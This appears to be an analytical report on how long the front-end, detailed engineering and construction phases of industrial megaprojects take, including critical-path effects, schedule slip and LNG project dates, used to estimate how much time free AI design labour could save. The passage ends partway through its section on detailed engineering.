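# How much of a megaproject's time and cost goes to engineering design, and how much time faster design could save

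## The design phases of a large plant and the ways to measure them

Large industrial plants, such as oil refineries, gas liquefaction terminals and chemical works, go through several stages of design before construction starts, and design continues well into construction. The industry calls such a project a megaproject if it costs more than about one billion US dollars. An owner, usually an oil, chemical or mining company, decides what to build and pays for it. Engineering contractors do most of the drawing, and often the same contractor also buys the equipment and runs the building site, under an engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contract. If artificial intelligence made design labour nearly free, the effect on a plant's opening date would depend on how long design takes, how much of that time designers spend working, and whether anyone else on the project is waiting for them.

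Front-end loading (FEL) is the work of defining a project before the owner commits the full money at the final investment decision (FID). Everything after FID is execution. Westney and Dahl (2019), in *‘Enhanced front-end loading’ aims for assurance in project planning*, trace the idea to a 1986 report by the Construction Industry Institute (CII), a research body at the University of Texas at Austin. CII argued that an owner has the most influence over a project in its early stages.

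*A Systematic Literature Review* (Williams, Vo and colleagues, 2019) considered 524 papers and other works and found no clear definition of the "front end". *Front-end Loading*, a 1999 paper by Batavia from the contractor Bechtel, starts front-end loading (FEL) only after the business plan and the choice of technology. A more common scheme, used by the benchmarking firm Independent Project Analysis (IPA), has three stages, FEL 1 to FEL 3, with a decision gate after each.

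### From business idea to startup

Suppose a company wants to build an ammonia plant for $2 billion. (The plant and its numbers are invented.)

In FEL 1 the company looks for a business case. Analysts forecast demand for ammonia and the price of natural gas, pick a rough capacity, and estimate the cost by scaling from existing plants. Engineers draw little more than a block diagram with a box for each process step. At the gate, executives decide whether to fund further study. IPA's *Defending the Front-End Loading (FEL) 1 Gate* reports that people most often answered "sometimes" when asked how often their FEL 1 projects addressed a true business need and explored the alternatives thoroughly.

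FEL 2, or scope development, settles what the plant will consist of. Engineers compare sites, capacities and process licences. They draw process flow diagrams (PFDs), which show the main equipment and the quantity, temperature and pressure of each stream between the pieces. At the second gate, executives choose one concept and pay for its engineering.

Most of the engineering in FEL 3 is called front-end engineering design (FEED). Its central product is the set of piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs), which show every pipe, valve and instrument and how they connect. Engineers also write equipment specifications and finalize the plot plan, while planners work out the schedule, the contracts and the budget. IPA (2025) puts FID at the end of this stage. The owner can also end the project at any gate. Gibson (2021), in *A Short Overview of Front End Planning*, notes that an owner can quickly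 cancel a project that no longer fits its business or regulatory requirements and turn to the next candidate.

Detailed engineering, procurement, construction and commissioning follow FID. Detailed engineering produces purchase specifications and construction drawings, which show the exact position, dimensions and material of each foundation, beam and pipe. The University of Texas at Austin's *10-10 Glossary*, which CII's benchmarking questionnaires rely on, defines each phase by events. Engineering runs from the award of the engineering contract to the release of the last approved drawings. Procurement ends when all the made-to-order equipment has reached the site. Construction runs from the first foundations or piles to mechanical completion, when the plant is finished but has not yet run. Commissioning crews then flush and dry the pipes, test the controls and run systems on inert fluids,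 according to *Recommended Practice No. 10S-90*, the glossary of the cost engineering association AACE International. After that, operators bring in natural gas and make the first ammonia.

The gates after the final investment decision (FID) are less strict. Contractors commonly release drawings in packages, starting with the foundations, so that crews can dig while designers are still routing pipe.

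### How complete the design is, and how good the estimate

Each gate needs a cost estimate, and the estimate can be no better than the drawings under it. AACE International sorts estimates for process plants into five classes according to how far the design has come. Christensen and Dysert (2011), in *Cost Estimate Classification System*, give these ranges:

| Class | Share of full definition | Typical use | Low side | High side |
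|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–2% | Screening concepts | −20% to −50% | +30% to +100% |
| 4 | 1–15% | Feasibility study | −15% to −30% | +20% to +50% |
| 3 | 10–40% | Budget authorization | −10% to −20% | +10% to +30% |
| 2 | 30–75% | Cost control or bidding | −5% to −15% | +5% to +20% |
| 1 | 65–100% | Checking or bidding | −3% to −10% | +3% to +15% |

(The figures are from the 2011 text. AACE International's *Cost Estimate Classification System* (2020) is a later revision, which costs non-members $100.)

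The documents determine the class, and the percentages only correlate with them. A Class 5 estimate needs a block diagram that the main parties accept, Class 4 needs PFDs ready for design use, and Class 3 needs P&IDs ready for design use. The three classes therefore correspond roughly to the ends of FEL 1, FEL 2 and FEL 3. The low and high sides of each class's accuracy range vary with project risk. For the $2 billion ammonia plant, a Class 3 band could be as narrow as $1.8 billion to $2.2 billion or as wide as $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion, and the actual cost should fall inside the band about 80% of the time. However, AACE International's *Guide to Cost Estimate Classification Systems* (2022) notes that on very complex projects, or at companies with weak project systems, it is not uncommon for the high side to be more than twice the published value.

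According to AACE International, Class 3 is also the level at which most prudent owners will commit full funding. The table allows for anything from 10% to 40% of engineering to be complete at that point, but other sources give figures near a quarter. Batavia puts the estimate for full funding at 20–30% of engineering. The National Academies report that, under its rules of 2000, the US Department of Energy asked Congress for project funding when design was 20–30% complete. *Alignment of Work Phase Terminology* (2016), a one-page comparison of phase names, puts engineering at 25% complete at the end of FEL 3. These figures suggest that about three quarters of the engineering remains to be done at FID.

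Some owners commit earlier or later. AACE International mentions oil producers that commit at Class 4 because they must sign development agreements, and governments that wait until they have tenders, at Class 2. A copy of an existing plant can reach Class 3 with a small fraction of the engineering, since the designers only mark up old P&IDs, while a new process takes far more.

Westney and Dahl also warn that complete drawings and plans are not necessarily correct. They give the example of a scheduler who assumes that thousands of construction workers will get visas for a refinery in a developing country as quickly as they did for a plant in a European industrial park. Finishing the package sooner would not correct that assumption.

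### Cost, hours and months

Design's share of a project can be measured by cost, engineering hours or elapsed months. Share of cost is the cost of design divided by total installed cost, which is the full capital cost of the finished plant, including engineering and management. Share of engineering hours is the engineering hours booked in one phase divided by all the engineering hours on the project. Share of elapsed months is the length of a phase divided by the length of the project, both in calendar months.

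Design's shares of a project's cost, engineering hours and schedule can differ widely. Suppose FEL 2 and FEL 3 of the ammonia plant take 24 months together, and the plant starts up 80 months after FEL 2 begins. In those 24 months, engineers book 600,000 of the project's 3 million engineering hours. At $110 an hour, that is $66 million, and soil borings, licence fees and the owner's own staff bring the total to $100 million. FEL 2 and FEL 3 then account for 5% of the project's cost, 20% of its engineering hours and 30% of the time from the start of FEL 2 to startup.

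Design accounts for a smaller share of a plant's cost than of its schedule because about 170 people working for two years cost little compared with thousands of welders and the steel they weld. Halving the cost of this work would save 2.5% of the capital, but that figure doesn't show whether the plant would open any earlier.

The engineering hours a phase takes are also a poor guide to how many months it lasts. In the company scheme in *Alignment of Work Phase Terminology*, the two stages before full funding last 3–9 and 6–8 months and bring engineering to 25% complete. Detailed engineering then covers nearly all the rest in 9–12 months, so the first quarter of the engineering can take longer than the other three quarters. This is only an illustration, because the source is one company's terminology sheet and has no project data on typical durations.

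Two further problems arise in calculating design's share of a project's length. First, cost shares add up to 100%, but the phases' durations can add up to more than the project's length because phases overlap (schedulers call this concurrency). For example, the 56 months after FID at the ammonia plant might contain 24 months of detailed engineering, 30 of procurement, 36 of construction and 6 of commissioning, a total of 96. Second, the project's length depends on which starting point is used. Cycle time, in IPA's usage, runs from the start of FEL 2 to startup, while execution time runs from FID to completion of the plant. The 24 months of front-end work are therefore 30% of cycle time but are not included in execution time. IPA's own glossary, however, defines execution as starting with detailed engineering, which may not begin at FID.

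Cost has the same problem to a lesser extent. The University of Texas at Austin glossary excludes land, site clearing, mass excavation and demolition from total project cost, so design makes up a larger share of that total than of everything the owner spent.

### Critical path and float

Even the share of elapsed months overstates what faster design could save, since some activities run alongside slower ones. Here are five activities from the ammonia plant after FID, again with invented durations:

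| Activity | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the main compressor | 3 | FID |
| Order, build and deliver the compressor | 18 | Specification |
| Draw the foundations | 5 | FID |
| Pour the foundations | 6 | Foundation drawings |
| Install and connect the compressor | 4 | Delivery and foundations |

The foundations are ready in month 11, but the compressor doesn't arrive until month 21. The installation crew needs both, so it starts in month 21 and finishes in month 25. Specification, delivery and installation of the compressor form the critical path, the longest chain of dependent activities, which determines the earliest possible finish. The foundation work has ten months of float, meaning it could finish up to ten months later without delaying installation.

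If design took no time, the specification would take three months less and the foundation drawings five months less. The plant would be finished only three months earlier, in month 22 instead of month 25, because the foundation drawings are not on the critical path. The foundations would be ready in month 6 instead of month 11, and the compressor would now arrive in month 18, so the foundations' float would grow from ten months to twelve.

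Even on the critical path, shortening a task saves time only until another task holds up the project. If the manufacturer had a suitable compressor in stock and could deliver it in 2 months instead of 18, the project would finish 10 months earlier rather than 16, because the foundations would then be delaying the work.

### Two readings of free design labour

In the example, only the project's own designers worked faster. This is the narrow reading of "free design labour", in which the engineers and drafters who work for the owner and its engineering contractors finish instantly and at almost no cost, while everyone else works at today's pace. In the broad reading, vendors, reviewers and bidders also do their office work instantly.

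The difference can be large. Suppose bidders spend two of the compressor's 18 months preparing offers, the manufacturer's engineers spend three on their own design, and the other 13 go to casting, machining, testing and shipping. The compressor is then running pipe to pipe in month 17 under the broad reading and in month 22 under the narrow one. Foundry work, a year of environmental sampling and a public comment period fixed by law take just as long under either reading.

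Labour-bound time is the part of a design phase's elapsed time that would disappear if designers worked instantly. The example treats all three months of the compressor specification as labour-bound. On a real project, designers would spend some of that time waiting for a vendor's data or an owner's approval, and under the narrow reading those waits would remain.

### Who holds the data

Most of the benchmarks for phase lengths and design shares come from IPA and CII. IPA is a consulting firm, founded in 1987, whose clients are mostly large companies that own plants and mines. It collects data on 600 to 700 projects a year from the owners' project teams, and its database reached 20,000 projects in 2018, according to IPA's *Our History*. Two of its measures, the FEL Index and schedule slip, appear throughout the literature. The FEL Index rates how completely a team has defined its project,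 from Best to Inadequate. Schedule slip compares a project's actual duration with the one promised at authorization, so a project that was promised in 40 months and took 50 slipped by 25%.

CII's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) traces CII to 1983, when the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, recommended a body to lead construction research. Both owners and contractors belong to CII and fund it. CII's *Become a Member Company* lists annual dues of $39,600 for companies with revenues above $100 million and $19,800 for most smaller ones. Member benefits include access to the benchmarking.

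Outsiders can inspect very little of this data. IPA's databases are proprietary and are the source of everything it sells. CII's members submit their own project figures, which CII treats as "Company Confidential". Its *Code of Conduct* allows only aggregated data to be made public and requires outside researchers to sign confidentiality agreements. Few companies would share their real costs and delays without this secrecy, but it means outside readers can't recompute the averages with a different phase boundary or a different mix of plants. The projects also come from companies that pay for benchmarking, which may well run their projects better than most.

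IPA has a commercial stake in its finding that the quality of FEL is a key indicator of how projects turn out, because it sells training in FEL, such as the course *Front End Loading (FEL) and the Stage-Gated Process*. The finding may still be right, and IPA has seen far more projects than any of its critics, but its figures on the value of thorough FEL deserve more suspicion than its figures on how many months it takes.

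## Measuring the months before the investment decision

The best public figures for the length of a megaproject come from *Megaprojects Don't Have to Fail*, a talk that Edward Merrow, IPA's founder, gave to the National Academies in 2021. The talk covered 514 industrial megaprojects from IPA's database. Their median execution time, counted from FID, was 44 months, and their average cycle time, counted from the start of FEL 2, was 66 months. The difference is 22 months for FEL 2 and FEL 3, or a third of the cycle.

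About 80 companies owned these projects. Costs ranged from $1 billion to $116 billion in 2011 dollars, with a median of $3.6 billion. South America had 19% of the projects, Europe and the Middle East 15% each, and the United States 13%. Only 27% used any new technology, so most design teams were working with processes that had been built before. The average project received its full funding in 2009.

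### Why 22 months is probably too long

Merrow gave a median for execution but an average for the cycle, and the two don't subtract cleanly. A few very slow projects raise an average a lot and a median hardly at all. In this invented example, every project spends 16 months in FEL 2 and FEL 3:

| Project | Front end (months) | Execution (months) | Cycle (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 34 | 50 |
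| B | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| C | 16 | 44 | 60 |
| D | 16 | 52 | 68 |
| E | 16 | 80 | 96 |

The median execution time is 44 months and the average cycle time is 66 months, the same as in Merrow's data. Subtracting the first from the second gives a front end of 22 months, but no project spent more than 16 months on it. The extra six months come mostly from project E, whose slow execution raises the average cycle time.

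Merrow's data probably contain many projects like E. Only 174 of the 514 megaprojects succeeded by his criteria, which include finishing less than 25% late, and he says that megaprojects in trouble tend to fail badly rather than slightly. The front end took 18 months if the projects' average execution time was 48 months, or 14 months if it was 52.

The subtraction may also count some commissioning as front-end work, because cycle time ends at startup but execution time ends when the plant is complete. If commissioning then takes three months, three of the 22 months were spent on commissioning, not design.

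The 22 months could be too short. IPA counts detailed engineering as execution even when it begins before FID, so Merrow's 44 months could include a little time from before the decision.

A reasonable range for megaprojects authorized around 2009 is 15 to 22 months, or roughly a quarter to a third of the cycle. The lower end is a judgement, because only IPA holds the project-by-project figures needed to determine it.

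### What happens before FEL 2

Owners often work on a project for years before FEL 2 starts. Bill White, writing about a proposed liquefied natural gas (LNG) export terminal in Alaska, notes that sponsors typically spend years asking whether to build and whether the project makes business sense. Some of this time goes to FEL 1, and much of the rest goes to negotiating with governments, partners and customers.

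Merrow (2011), in *Industrial Megaprojects*, describes a case in which design got ahead of the negotiations. A European company was developing a project of about $7 billion in the Middle East, for which a local partner was supposed to provide discounted raw material. The talks over the discount made no progress while the design work continued. The company had invited bids and spent more than $250 million before its board insisted on a deal, and then it had to cancel. It turned out that the partner didn't have the raw material and hadn't wanted to admit it. With instant design, the company would still have had to cancel, but sooner and perhaps after spending less.

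For oil and gas fields, analysts often measure from the discovery of the field instead of from FEL 2. IHS Markit describes an oil producer, "Company A", whose deepwater projects took 5.2 years from discovery to FID and 8.5 years from discovery to production. Mihalyi (2021) found an average of 7 years from discovery to production for fields that owners did develop. Global Energy Monitor's average for projects that began operating in 2025 was 15.1 years, according to Outlook Business' *Oil & Gas Development Timelines Triple, Increasing Financial Risks*. In months, these figures compare with Merrow's as follows:

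| Projects | Starting point | Months to FID | Months from FID to the end | Total months | Share before FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrow's 514 megaprojects | Start of FEL 2 | 22 | 44 | 66 | 33% |
| Company A, deepwater | Discovery | 62 | 40 | 102 | 61% |
| Mihalyi's developed fields | Discovery | | | 84 | |
| Projects starting in 2025 | Discovery | | | 181 | |

Company A took about as long after FID as Merrow's megaprojects did. Nearly all of the difference between 33% and 61% therefore comes from the earlier starting point. (Company A was also slower than the competitors in the comparison, so 61% is probably above normal even for deepwater projects.)

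If Company A spent 22 of the 62 months on FEL 2 and FEL 3, the other 40 went to earlier work, such as drilling more wells to find out how much oil there was. Engineers do very little design work in that earlier period, so applying an AI speed-up to all 62 months would greatly overstate the time saved.

The averages from discovery also include fields that nobody was working on. In Mihalyi's data the standard deviation is 9 years, which is more than the average, so some fields must have waited for decades. A quarter of the fields had not reached production. Politics also matters, since a giant gas discovery in an autocracy was twice as likely to stay underground for 20 years as a similar one in a democracy.

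The same problem affects Global Energy Monitor's comparison of 15.1 years for recent projects with 4.9 years for those of 1960–1980. The recent group may include many old discoveries that owners left undeveloped until prices or technology improved. If so, the tripling is weak evidence of how fast companies design platforms.

JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, quotes Nandurdikar of IPA as saying that oil and gas companies spend only a third of the typical project cycle building something. This is compatible with Merrow's figures. The other two thirds include detailed engineering, which takes place after FID, so the fraction doesn't show that design before FID takes two thirds of the time.

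Owners also don't always wait until FID to decide whether to build. According to *Mitigating Risks of Early Commitment in New Energy Projects* (Wertz, 2022), most businesses decide to go ahead at the end of FEL 2, and reverse that decision at FID only if something fundamental has changed. So a faster FEL 3 would speed up projects that owners already intend to build, while a faster FEL 2 would help them decide and drop bad projects sooner.

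### Slower since the pandemic

The front end has become longer since most of Merrow's projects went through it. Mishra (2025), IPA's president, reports in *4 Big Challenges for Project and Engineering Leaders to Solve* that the time from the start of FEL 2 to FID has grown by 15% since the pandemic for projects of the same complexity, and blames mainly a shortage of experienced staff. A 15% increase would turn 22 months into about 25, and 15 months into about 17.

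Comparing projects of the same complexity matters because the increase could otherwise be due only to owners taking on harder projects. However, Mishra gives the figure in a footnote, without the number of projects or their durations in months. Most projects in IPA's database are much smaller than megaprojects, so the increase for megaprojects could be different.

Large projects have also lost about 20% of their execution speed over two decades, according to an article by Aditya Munshi of IPA in the same newsletter as Marton (2025), *The Path to Better Site and Sustaining Capital Projects*. If a 20% loss of speed means that projects take 25% longer, Merrow's 44 months of execution would become 55. That is an upper limit, because part of the slowdown had already happened by the time his projects were under construction. With a front end of 25 months and an execution time of 44 to 55 months,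 the front end still takes about a third of the total (31% to 36%).

The boundary between work done before and after FID is less clear than it used to be. Mishra says suppliers now take so long to deliver that owners order more of the slowest-to-arrive equipment, and commit a larger share of the capital, before FID. Some of the extra 15% might therefore be work that owners used to do after FID, rather than lost time.

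### FEL 2 and FEL 3 separately

IPA usually presents scope development and FEED together, without showing how the 22 months divide between them. Wallace's paper *IPA's Conceptual Schedule Duration Tool* describes a schedule tool IPA sells, which predicts a single duration for FEL and separate durations for detailed engineering, procurement, construction and startup.

The one-page company scheme in *Alignment of Work Phase Terminology* does separate them, with 3–9 months for the stage that roughly matches FEL 2 and 6–8 months for the next. The total is 9–17 months, mostly below the range of 15 to 22 months. The scheme may describe smaller plants, or planned durations that leave out delays between stages.

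Scaling the midpoints of the ranges to total 22 months gives about 10 months for FEL 2 and 12 for FEL 3. Using the ends of the ranges instead gives 6 to 13 months for FEL 2. An even split is good enough for a rough estimate, but only this one weak source supports it.

FEL 3 contains about five times as much engineering as FEL 2 but takes roughly the same time. In the same scheme, FEL 2 takes engineering from 1% to 5% complete, and FEL 3 takes it from 5% to 25%. The speed of drawing is therefore unlikely to limit FEL 2. An owner in FEL 2 is still choosing a site, a capacity and a process, and Merrow says that the basic technical data, such as the composition of the raw materials, should be complete by the middle of this stage. If the data are late, the designers either wait or design the wrong plant.

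Some projects also go through part of the front end twice. Merrow describes executives who demand a 20% cut in the cost estimate a few months before FID. The team can make a real cut only by changing what the plant includes, and he says the project would then need another year or two to be ready again. Two passes could therefore take twice as long as the average front end. Suppose that three projects out of four need 16 months and the fourth needs an extra 18 months for a second pass. The fourth project raises the average to 20.5 months. Faster design would save the most time on that project, because much of a second pass is redoing drawings and estimates.

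Projects that reuse a standard design show roughly what happens when much of the design already exists. Wertz discusses businesses such as hydrogen supply and some wind and solar power, where developers must bid for a contract before they have finished FEL 2. Fully standardized equipment typically makes up 60–80% of the cost of these projects. Wertz says they move through FEL much more quickly than others, but gives no durations in months. Project teams must still study each site's soil, access roads and permits, which a company can't standardize in advance.

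### How far early schedules miss

Many published durations are planned, not actual, and early plans are far too short. Wallace compared planned and actual schedules for more than 2,000 projects. Targets set at FEL 1 slipped by 50% on average, and those set at FEL 3 slipped by 17%. Wallace's article appeared in IPA's newsletter in June 2021, so the sample comes largely from before the pandemic.

Individual projects vary widely around these averages. For FEL 1 targets, the range that contains 80% of the projects is more than 120 percentage points wide. If that range were symmetrical around the average, 80% of projects with an FEL 1 target of 44 months would take between 40 and 92 months.

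A fair estimate of AI's effect on schedules compares actual durations with each other, or targets set at the same stage. Suppose a company announces that its next plant will take 44 months with AI doing the design, a third less than the 66 months its earlier plants took. If the 44 months is an ordinary FEL 1 target, the average slip of 50% would bring it back to 66 months, and AI would have saved no time.

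More recent results are no better than Wallace's. Munshi puts the average slip of large projects at around 18%, roughly double what it was two decades ago. Paul Barshop, writing in the same newsletter as Mishra, found an average slip of 25% in 436 projects that owners started and finished in a period that included the pandemic. The 12 low-carbon projects he compared them with slipped by 46%.

Barshop attributes this to the deadlines that governments had attached to their subsidies, which led owners to accept schedules 14% faster than average. In his example, an owner plans to execute a project in 26 months when it would normally take 30, and it ends up taking 38, eight months longer than normal. The 12 projects were small, averaging about $100 million, but the owner of a megaproject with a political deadline could easily make the same mistake.

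IPA sells schedule estimates, so it profits from the belief that owners can't make their own, but others have found delays too. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Project execution internationally* cites a 2014 study by the consultancy EY of 365 oil and gas projects above $1 billion, 73% of which were late. It also cites the UK's oil and gas regulator, which examined 58 projects from 2011 to 2016 and found that the 38 completed ones finished an average of 10 months late.

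Wallace's claims for IPA's own tool are weaker. The tool uses regression, which fits a formula to the durations of past projects. Wallace calls it "highly accurate" because the average difference between its forecasts and the actual durations is zero. But a tool that was a year too high on half of the projects and a year too low on the rest would also have an average error of zero, and an ordinary regression always has zero average error on the projects used to fit it. The zero average shows that the tool isn't biased towards optimism, which is better than most project teams manage, but it doesn't show how accurate the forecast is for a single plant.

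Good design before FID doesn't guarantee a realistic schedule either. Tyler Griswold and Luke Wallace, in the same newsletter as Wertz, describe a pharmaceutical megaproject whose front-end engineering and planning were about as good as they can get. The P&IDs were complete, equipment suppliers had given firm quotes, and IPA judged the cost target reasonable. But only about 15% of comparable projects had been as fast as the team's schedule required, and the company relaxed the schedule after IPA pointed this out.

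Merrow describes a company that ignored such comparisons. Its chief executive mentioned a date for several deepwater oil projects at an investor meeting. A vice president then set out to deliver them in 70% of the average time and for 70% of the average cost, with an inexperienced contractor. The largest project was four years late.

### Projects with public dates

Individual projects provide a rough check on these averages. LNG terminals are the easiest to follow because owners announce FIDs to customers and investors. Gas Strategies' *FLNG Out of Step* (2026) notes that terminal developers often start with a preliminary study of technical viability (pre-FEED) while working on marketing and financing.

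Argus Media listed the dates that six US projects were aiming for in 2026. The months in this table run from the end of the quarter in which the owner hoped to take FID to the middle of the period given for first exports. The last column shows the share of the cycle that the front end would take if each project had spent Merrow's 22 months on it.

| Project | Capacity (million tonnes a year) | FID target | First exports | Months between | Front-end share at 22 months |
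|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth | 9.5 | Q2 2026 | 2029–30 | 42 | 34% |
| Texas LNG | 4.0 | Q2 2026 | 2030 | 48 | 31% |
| Delfin, first floating unit | 4.4 | Q2 2026 | 2030–31 | 54 | 29% |
| Sabine Pass stage 5 | 20.0 | Q1 2027 | 2030–31 | 45 | 33% |
| Plaquemines expansion | 31.0 | Q1 2027 | 2028–29 | 21 | 51% |
| Corpus Christi stage 4 | 24.0 | Q3 2027 | 2032 | 57 | 28% |

(For Plaquemines and Corpus Christi, the export dates are estimates for the first phase only. Where the owner gives two years, the number of months could be wrong by a year in either direction.)

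The average is about 45 months, almost the same as Merrow's median of 44. The agreement is partly luck, because these are planned durations, and if they slip by 17% the average will be 52 months. The share of the cycle spent before FID also depends heavily on what happens after it. The same 22 months are half of Plaquemines's cycle but less than a third of Corpus Christi's.

Construction can also continue after first exports. Argus Media reports that Rio Grande LNG in Texas, which has already passed FID, expects to begin exports in September 2027 but will keep adding production lines until 2031. Its execution time is several years longer if measured to the last line instead of the first. A large front-end share may therefore result only from choosing the earlier end point.

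Nuclear power plants are at the other extreme. Merrow reported that the Finnish reactor Olkiluoto 3 was loading fuel after 186 months (15.5 years) of execution, and that the French reactor Flamanville 3 was on course to take 187 months from authorization. Even if the front end of such a plant lasted five years, it would be only about a quarter of the total. Merrow blames the long execution on design changes that continued well after authorization, and says that builders re-engineered almost everything even when using a supposedly standard design. The median schedule slip of the 74 nuclear projects in his data was 65%.

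The start date of the front end is much harder to find in public sources than the date of FID. For example, Oil & Gas Journal's *US shale gas-advantaged projects strain toward finish line* says that the chemical company CPChem first explored its US Gulf Coast complex in 2010. The year a company first considered a project is at best the start of FEL 1, and measuring from it would make the front end look longer than it was. Merrow's average is less precise than a set of dated projects would be, but every project in it starts at the same stage.

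### Active design and years on hold

A project can spend months between FEL 2 and FID with hardly anyone designing. Commonwealth LNG is a recent example. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Liquefaction growth continues, but LNG market length looms*, the owner planned in 2025 to take FID that September and start up in the first quarter of 2029. The project already had its export permits from the US Department of Energy, and the owner was signing 20-year sales contracts. By 2026 the FID target had moved to the second quarter of that year, up to nine months later, and the first-export target to 2029–30.

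Unfinished design probably didn't cause much of this delay. Argus Media reports that in late December the owner cleared its main contractor to buy major equipment, which a contractor can't sensibly do without specifications. The gap between FID and startup stayed at about 41 or 42 months, so the delay in the decision seems to have delayed startup by about the same amount. Saving a month before FID can bring startup forward by a full month, but only if the owner is then ready to decide.

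Delfin, a developer of floating LNG plants, had hoped to make the final investment decision on its second unit in early 2026. Argus Media thought this unlikely unless Delfin announced new sales contracts. Customers had signed binding agreements for about 3.3 million of the 13.2 million tonnes a year planned across three units, a shortfall that more design work would not have reduced.

Munshi writes that in 2024 IPA's clients postponed about 30% of the interviews that IPA had scheduled to check whether projects were ready for execution, some by a few weeks and others indefinitely. They said that the cost estimate was too high, the team wasn't ready, FEED was taking longer than expected, or the project no longer made economic sense. Faster design would directly shorten FEED, might help some of the teams that weren't ready, and could let an owner try a cheaper design sooner. Munshi doesn't say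 how often each reason came up, so the share of the delays that faster design could have prevented is unknown.

Weak projects can stay in this state for a long time. Barshop and Marton (2024), in *Early Uncertainty in Sustainability-Driven Projects*, describe projects in areas such as carbon capture that enter FEL 2 or even FEL 3 without a sound business case, stall there and are eventually cancelled. They mention a carbon dioxide pipeline whose developer put it on hold after South Dakota regulators refused a permit. Cancelled projects have no execution time or startup date, so averages like Merrow's leave out these projects and the design work that went into them.

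The Alaska LNG terminal has been on hold for much longer. White put its cost at $45 billion to $65 billion and said it was in pre-FEED. The Office of the Federal Coordinator's *Final investment decision* (2014) cites a state estimate of $2.4 billion for pre-FEED and FEED on the whole system, including 800 miles of pipeline. More than a decade later, the *US LNG Outlook Report* still called the project "long-stalled" and described FID as only a possibility.

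Including Alaska LNG in an average would add a front end of more than ten years, and design wasn't moving the project forward for most of that time. According to the *US LNG Outlook Report*, the project began to make progress again after a change of ownership. An estimate of what AI could save should start from the 15 to 25 months of FEL 2 and FEL 3, and even those include some waiting.

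## Measuring detailed engineering and the part of it that holds up construction

Public figures suggest that detailed engineering takes roughly a year to a year and a half on a large process plant, and possibly longer on the biggest. Most of that work happens while manufacturers are building equipment and crews are working on site, so finishing it sooner would not by itself open the plant sooner. The exception is the period just after the final investment decision (FID), probably three to eight months on a megaproject, when the contractor can't yet order the main equipment or issue the first construction drawings.

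### Published durations

IPA sells its predictions for the separate phases, so outsiders have to work out the durations from contractors' schedules, academic papers and project planners' remarks. *Alignment of Work Phase Terminology* includes a one-page company scheme that allows 9–12 months for detailed engineering, but no project data supports it.

In *Benchmarking schedule data*, an undated thread on a forum for project schedulers, Arape asked for typical durations to defend a bid schedule. Arape's own figure was 35 months from the start of FEED to mechanical completion. Peter Holroyd, another scheduler, replied that polymer plants take 36 months from basic design to readiness for startup on a standard schedule and 28 months on a world-class one. He added that equipment deliveries could take 24 to 32 of those months.

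*Onshore Oil and Gas Design Schedule Management Process Through Time-Impact Simulations Analyses* (Yi, Lee and Ahn, 2019) gives schedules of 55 and 42 months for two overseas oil and gas plants built by a Korean contractor. The contractor had an 85% chance of meeting each schedule if nothing unforeseen happened, but unforeseen events did occur and both plants took longer.

| Source | Period | Months |
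|---|---|---|
| Company scheme | Detailed engineering | 9–12 |
| Holroyd, polymer plants | Delivery of main equipment | 24–32 |
| Holroyd, polymer plants | Basic design to readiness for startup | 28–36 |
| Arape | FEED to mechanical completion | 35 |
| Yi and colleagues, project 1 | Whole EPC schedule | 55 |
| Yi and colleagues, project 2 | Whole EPC schedule | 42 |
| Merrow's megaprojects | FID to completion (median) | 44 |

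None of these sources gives the length of construction alone. If crews start on the foundations 6 to 12 months after FID and finish in month 44, construction takes 32 to 38 months. With 9 to 12 months of engineering and 24 to 32 months of deliveries added, the total would be 65 to 82 months, far more than the 44 months that execution takes.

### A rule of thumb that adds up to 100%

A rule of thumb that Charleston-Joseph Orbe posted in Arape's thread, without a source, divides a project into 24% design, 28% procurement, 36% construction and 12% testing and commissioning. Design would then take 10.6 months of a 44-month execution, and a reader might conclude that free design labour would open the plant 10.6 months earlier.

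The rest of the thread shows that the percentages are weak evidence. Arape applied them to a polymer plant with a 30-month schedule and got 8, 9, 11 and 4 months, which add up to 32 because Arape rounded each figure up. Orbe then divided these months by their total, got 25%, 28%, 34% and 13%, and told Arape that their benchmarks differed, when the only difference was the rounding.

Arape and Orbe also defined procurement differently. Arape assumed that it ended when the buyer placed the order, while Orbe counted until the goods reached the site. Nine months may be long enough to place orders, but it is much shorter than the 24 to 32 months that Holroyd gave for deliveries. The schedule that Arape's company based on its past projects looked "fully different" from the rule.

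The shares also add up to 100%, so they don't allow for phases that overlap, as they do on most large plants. The rule is therefore weak evidence of how long design takes, and it provides no evidence of how long design holds up the project.

### How an order leads to a foundation

Buying a large machine is part of designing the plant around it. In the simplified schedule for the invented $2 billion ammonia plant, designers finished the drawings for the compressor's foundation five months after FID. In practice they could have drawn only part of the foundation by then, because they wouldn't yet have known exactly how much the compressor weighs, how strongly it vibrates or where its bolts go. The manufacturer works these out after winning the order.

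This table adds that link to the schedule. It assumes the designers need two more months for the foundation drawings after the manufacturer sends its figures. The last column uses the narrow reading of free design labour, in which only the contractor's designers work instantly.

| Step | Who does it | Finished (month after FID) | Finished with instant designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the compressor | Contractor's designers | 3 | 0 |
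| Prepare offers | Bidders | 5 | 2 |
| Design the compressor and send drawings | Manufacturer | 8 | 5 |
| Complete the foundation drawings | Contractor's designers | 10 | 5 |
| Pour the foundation | Site crew | 16 | 11 |
| Build and deliver the compressor | Manufacturer | 21 | 18 |
| Install and connect the compressor | Site crew | 25 | 22 |

The contractor can order the compressor before the plant's drawings are finished, using an early specification that covers requirements such as the gas, flow, pressures and applicable standards. Once the manufacturer's drawings arrive, the designers can finalize the design of the foundation and the pipes, which must meet the compressor's nozzles at exactly the right place and angle. They issue the foundation drawings first and keep working on the pipes, which the crew won't need until much later.

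By month 10, the crew is pouring concrete and the manufacturer is building the compressor, while the designers are still routing pipe. Across the whole plant, contractors issue drawings for the foundations first, then the steel structures, then the pipes, and finally most of the cables and instruments.

As in the simpler schedule, instant design saves only the three months spent on the specification. Faster foundation drawings save no more time, because the finished foundation then sits idle for seven months instead of five.

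### From FID to the first orders and drawings

At the start of execution, the contractor works to order the equipment that takes longest to deliver and to produce enough drawings to keep the first crews busy. This work runs in parallel, so the delay to the project equals the time taken by the longer task, not the sum of both.

Detailed engineering takes 9–12 months in the company scheme. If the first foundation drawings come out between a third and half of the way through, they are ready 3 to 6 months after FID. These fractions are a judgement based on contractors' habit of drawing foundations first.

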